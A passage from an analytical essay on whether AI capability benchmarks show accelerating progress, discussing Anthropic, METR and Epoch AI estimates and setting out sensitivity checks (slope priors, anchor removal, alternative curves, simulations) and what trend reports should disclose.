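A single high score can also have causes other than measurement or a lasting change of pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been behind on the ECI and caught up, or that it might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. A one-off increase in compute would raise the trend line without making it permanently steeper.

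The score of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, supports the idea of a jump. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight frontier systems up to Opus 4.6 and found growth of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 may be a less ambitious system, so its score does not prove that Anthropic's progress had returned to its old pace.

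Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates the ratio only from systems that set a new record. This is a reasonable way to follow the frontier, but an unusually high score stays in the trend and later, ordinary scores cannot lower it. If the breakpoint falls just before an exceptional system, the estimated speed-up can remain high until another system sets a record.

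### The reported doubling since October 2025

Anthropic reported a more sustained acceleration in later system cards. The ratio was at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. In its report of 5 November 2026, METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

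METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer systems that the company has not released. With released systems alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased systems are included.

Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with both possibilities. Among Anthropic systems that set a company record, scores rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 18 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The later rate is 1.4 times the earlier one, but it is based on five systems and has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it is compatible with anything from no change to a doubling. The scores also do not extend to the unreleased systems that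 METR examined.

Adding unreleased systems makes dating harder, because a company may finish training a system months before releasing it. If a trend uses release dates for older systems and training completion dates for newer ones, its later part is compressed. With a two-month delay, a year of progress would appear to take ten months, making growth look 20% faster. A trend should therefore date every system at the same stage of development.

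The result also depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the typical earlier rate were 20% higher than the rate in those years, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Overall, it estimates that the rate of improvement on well-defined tasks roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, slightly wider than the confidence interval from the index alone.

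METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls that share very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

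Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. As Infobae reports, METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

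## Running and reporting the sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis means refitting the same scores under different assumptions to see whether a reported trend changes. Outsiders can do this with the ECI because Ho and colleagues published their code, but they cannot do it with Anthropic's internal data.

The analyst should first choose one number to compare across all refits. For a claimed acceleration, this is the slope ratio, the growth rate after the suspected break divided by the rate before it. Average growth is a poor substitute. Over two equal periods, steady growth of 0.5 units a year has the same average as growth of 0.25 followed by 0.75, but the slope ratios are 1 and 3. Holding the break date fixed at first helps, because any change in the ratio then comes from the item response model. Afterward, the analyst can estimate the date separately in each fit.

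| Refit | What it isolates | Result that should worry the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Common slope, free slopes, and slopes pulled towards a common value | Differences in slope between items | The speed-up appears under only one of them |
| Each anchor and bridging model removed in turn | Dependence on a single link | One removal changes the ratio by more than its margin of error |
| Only benchmarks that span the break | The arrival of new benchmarks | The speed-up vanishes, but survives in random subsets of the same size |
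| A different curve | The spacing of very high and very low scores | Curves that fit equally well give different ratios |
| Several abilities | A change in the mix of skills | The ratio depends on how much weight each ability gets |
| Simulated steady progress | Gaps in the data and the fitting method | Steady progress often produces a ratio as large as the real one |

### Varying how far the slopes can differ

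The log-normal slope prior described earlier lets the analyst move gradually from a common slope to free slopes. Its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, τ (tau), is zero for a common slope and very large for free slopes. At τ = 0.25, about two-thirds of the slopes should lie within a factor of 1.28 of the typical one. The analyst refits the model at several values of τ, such as 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and plots the slope ratio against τ. The scores, noise model and software have to stay the same so that any change in the ratio can be attributed to τ.

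If the speed-up is about the same at every τ, it does not depend on the slopes. If it appears only when τ is near zero, the assumption of equal slopes probably created it. If it appears only when τ is large, a few badly measured slopes may be responsible. Predictions of held-out scores can show which values of τ should get the most weight.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test of this kind. METR pulled the slopes of individual AI systems towards their average and checked predictions for task families left out of the fit. The predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger and were best when all systems shared one slope. Sharing one slope turns METR's model into a one-parameter model and lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to a little over 8. That difference is about two months of progress if the horizon doubles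 every four months.

METR reports this result for individual systems, not as a growth rate. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an ECI refitted with one slope for all benchmarks, or to have published any AI capability trend estimated under both common and free item slopes. The effect on the ECI's slope ratio is therefore known only from rough calculations, such as the earlier estimate that equal slopes would raise the ratio from 1.95 to about 2.9.

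Any penalty on the slopes should also pull them towards a sensible value. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty that pulled the slopes towards zero. This tended to lower the time horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look faster. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and changed those of earlier systems less.

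### Removing links and benchmarks

The analyst next removes one anchor or bridging model at a time, refits the model and records the slope ratio. GPT-4 shows why this matters, since leaving it out of Epoch AI's trend line lowered the ratio from 2.2 to 1.3. Small changes can also add up. If rᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio without anchor i, r̄ is the average of these logarithms and n is the number of anchors, a standard estimate of the uncertainty is

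standard error = √[((n − 1)/n) × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Suppose that removing each of ten anchors in turn changes the logarithm of the ratio by 0.05, upwards for five and downwards for the other five. No single removal moves the ratio by more than about 5%, but the standard error is 0.15, or about 15%. The formula treats the anchors as independent, so the analyst should remove closely related benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their fit. Removing only one half would then understate how much the result depends on the original benchmark.

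Removing a group of items together can reveal more than removing them one at a time. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, most systems' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can matter for a system near the top of the suite.

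To test whether new benchmarks created a bend, the analyst keeps only the benchmarks on which several systems from each side of the break scored well away from 0% and 100%. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis decided against refitting the ECI on earlier or later subsets of benchmarks, because thinner data could hide a real change. Comparing the results with those from random subsets of the same size addresses much of this problem. If the bend appears in most random subsets but not in the benchmarks that span the break, its disappearance is probably not due to a lack of data.

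A related refit scores each system only on benchmarks that came out before it did. Designers could not have tailored these benchmarks to the system, but older benchmarks have had more time to leak into training data.

Ho and colleagues re-estimated growth 100 times, each time removing a random set of benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, close to their main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that average growth does not depend on a handful of benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about the acceleration, because newer benchmarks are usually still steeper than older ones after random removal, so any bias from that pattern remains.

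They also tested whether developers had trained for particular tests. Using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared nine that large AI companies had publicly reported with ten that the companies had not. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's growth. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large (the average p-value was 0.22). The test compares average abilities, so it could miss an advantage that grew over time.

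### Changing the curve and the trend line

Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a clipped line, on which the expected score rises linearly with ability until it reaches 100%. The two fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve, 0.868 for the clipped line, and a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. But they space the systems differently. On the logistic curve, a rise in score from 50% to 73% represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%, while on the clipped line it represents about one and a half times as much. Ho and colleagues did not compare the slope ratios that the two curves imply, so the effect on the acceleration remains untested.

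METR tried a wider range of curves, including some with no fixed formula. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% (about 0.6 of a doubling) and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive system because it was closest to the end of the task suite, so the choice of curve most affects the newest part of the trend.

Much of this sensitivity comes from rare mistakes on easy tasks. If the curve gives a system a 99.999% chance of success, a failure lowers the log-likelihood by 11.5, compared with 0.7 for a failure at 50%. Penalties this large flatten the whole fitted curve. One of METR's alternatives caps the chance of success at 99.5%, which reduces the penalty for the same failure to 5.3.

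Errors in estimated task difficulty can also make the curves differ. METR estimates that four-fifths of individual human completion times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. To correct for this, it added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 38 minutes with separate slopes and 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared slope, so most of the gap between the two estimates disappeared. METR warns that this extrapolation is very uncertain.

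The analysis needs to vary the trend line as well as the item response curve. Epoch AI fitted its eight trend shapes to data defined in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One definition interpolates between record-setting systems, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four trends fitted to METR's data with a Bayesian item response model. The trends fit about equally well and are similar over the past, but they give very different forecasts. An analyst can therefore have good evidence of past growth without knowing which trend to extrapolate.

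### Allowing more than one ability

If the mix of skills in the benchmarks has changed, a model with several abilities can track each skill separately. In 2026, a Bayesian refit of the ECI's approach used four abilities and included groups of human test takers alongside the AI systems. Leaving aside guessing, the expected score on a benchmark was

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each a is the benchmark's weight on one ability, and d is the weighted sum that gives a score of 50%. The four abilities corresponded roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. This model predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability model did, with a log predictive score about 1,000 points higher (standard error 33). Some of the improvement may come from the human groups, since most people find the puzzles easy and the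 science questions hard, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern.

The data alone could not determine four abilities because only 6% of the possible scores existed. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities, and they agreed on one set only after the analysts assumed that human experts are at least as able as less skilled people, and that each release in a family of AI systems probably improves on the last, with larger gains expected after longer gaps. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller systems differently on long practical tasks.

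This refit is a weak test of acceleration because its assumption about releases pulls systems with few scores towards steady improvement. It showed no recent slowdown at the frontier and a possible speed-up on long practical tasks, but it doesn't settle whether progress sped up in 2024. To test that, an analyst could leave release dates out of the model and assign each benchmark to one of two abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, before fitting. The abilities then keep the same meaning from run to run, and each has its own slope ratio.

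### Simulating steady progress

A simulation shows how often each model would report a speed-up if there were none:

1. Fit the two-parameter model to the real scores, and keep its difficulties, slopes and noise levels.
2. Replace the abilities with a straight line over time, plus random differences between systems as large as the real ones.
3. Generate scores only for the combinations of system and benchmark that have real scores.
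4. Refit the data with common, free and partly pooled slopes, pick out the record-setting systems again, and calculate the slope ratio.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times.

Suppose the ratio from the real data is 1.95 and the free-slope fit gives at least 1.95 in 150 of the 1,000 simulated runs. The false-alarm rate is 15%, plus or minus about one percentage point. If the typical simulated ratio is 1.3 instead of 1, the method is also biased, and dividing 1.95 by 1.3 gives a rough corrected ratio of 1.5. Another set of runs with a true doubling shows how often the method would detect one.

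To see whether the bias comes from steeper benchmarks arriving later, the analyst can shuffle the slopes among the benchmarks and rerun the simulation. The analyst should also generate some data from another curve, because data from a two-parameter model give a two-parameter fit an advantage.

Ho and colleagues left out step 3 in the simulations that produced their 38% false-alarm rate. They gave each simulated system a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. Discarding extreme scores partly separates old systems from new benchmarks, but it does not reproduce evaluators' choices about which tests to run, so the false-alarm rate for the real data could be higher or lower than 38%.

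### Comparing fits with different units

Each refit may have its own zero and unit, so the analyst cannot directly compare slopes in points per year. The slope ratio has no unit, which makes it the best measure for comparing accelerations.

For the growth rate itself, the gap between two named systems can serve as the unit. In Ho and colleagues' table, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a gap of 1.05. Growth of 0.55 a year is therefore about half a GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gap a year. The same conversion makes it possible to compare their 2025 results with Epoch AI's figures from September 2026:

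| | 2025 paper | September 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 1.05 | 23.8 |
| Earlier growth, units a year | 0.352 | 6.4 |
| Later growth, units a year | 0.689 | 14.2 |
| Earlier growth, gaps a year | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Later growth, gaps a year | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Slope ratio | 1.95 | 2.2 |

The two analyses agree fairly well, although the 2025 paper divides the systems by date and the later one separates reasoning systems from the rest. Across GPT-4's 90% interval, the gap ranges from 19.9 to 29.2 points, which puts later growth between 0.49 and 0.71 gaps a year.

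Ideally, both named systems should come from before the suspected break. In the earlier two-benchmark example, later growth was 2 units a year with equal slopes and 1 with free slopes. If the gap between the first and last systems is used as the unit, these rates become 0.33 and 0.25, which are proportionally closer because the gap includes the disputed growth. With the gap between the first and third systems as the unit, the rates are 1 and 0.5, which preserves the twofold difference. GPT-4 and GPT-5 lie on either side of the 2024 break, so their gap is better suited to comparing average growth than to testing for acceleration.

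Ho and colleagues found that changing the reference benchmark moved their estimates very little. This eases concerns about side effects of the regularisation penalty, but it does not test the slopes or the curve.

They also added about 100 older scores, some from 2019. Measured growth fell to 0.42 units a year, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 hardly changed, at 0.99, so a change in the size of the unit does not explain the fall. The longer period includes years when measured growth was slower, though data for those years are sparse. Growth still accelerated in mid-2024, by a factor of about 1.7.

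All of these checks used the ECI's former least-squares method, so they need repeating with its current Bayesian one.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge a reported speed-up or slowdown only if the report includes:

- **Data:** the scores and their date, the rules for leaving systems out, and a table showing which systems took which benchmarks.
- **Test conditions:** the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and whether each score is the best of several settings.
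- **Model:** the curve, the treatment of slopes, any corrections for guessing or faulty questions, and the target and strength of every penalty or prior.
- **Links:** the anchors and bridging models on each side of the break, and the slope ratio without each of them.
- **Trend:** which systems count as the frontier, whether dates refer to release or to the end of training, and how the analyst chose the breakpoint. Anthropic's ratio for Claude Mythos Preview was 1.86 with one breakpoint and 4.3 with another.
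- **Results:** the slope ratio with common, free and partly pooled slopes, each with a margin of error, and average growth in gaps between named systems.
- **False alarms:** how often simulated steady progress produced a ratio as large as the reported one.
- **Unreported refits:** every other version the analyst tried, or a statement that there were none, such as the one Lewis gives.
- **Access:** the code and data, or the name of an outside group that has examined them and a description of what it could not publish.
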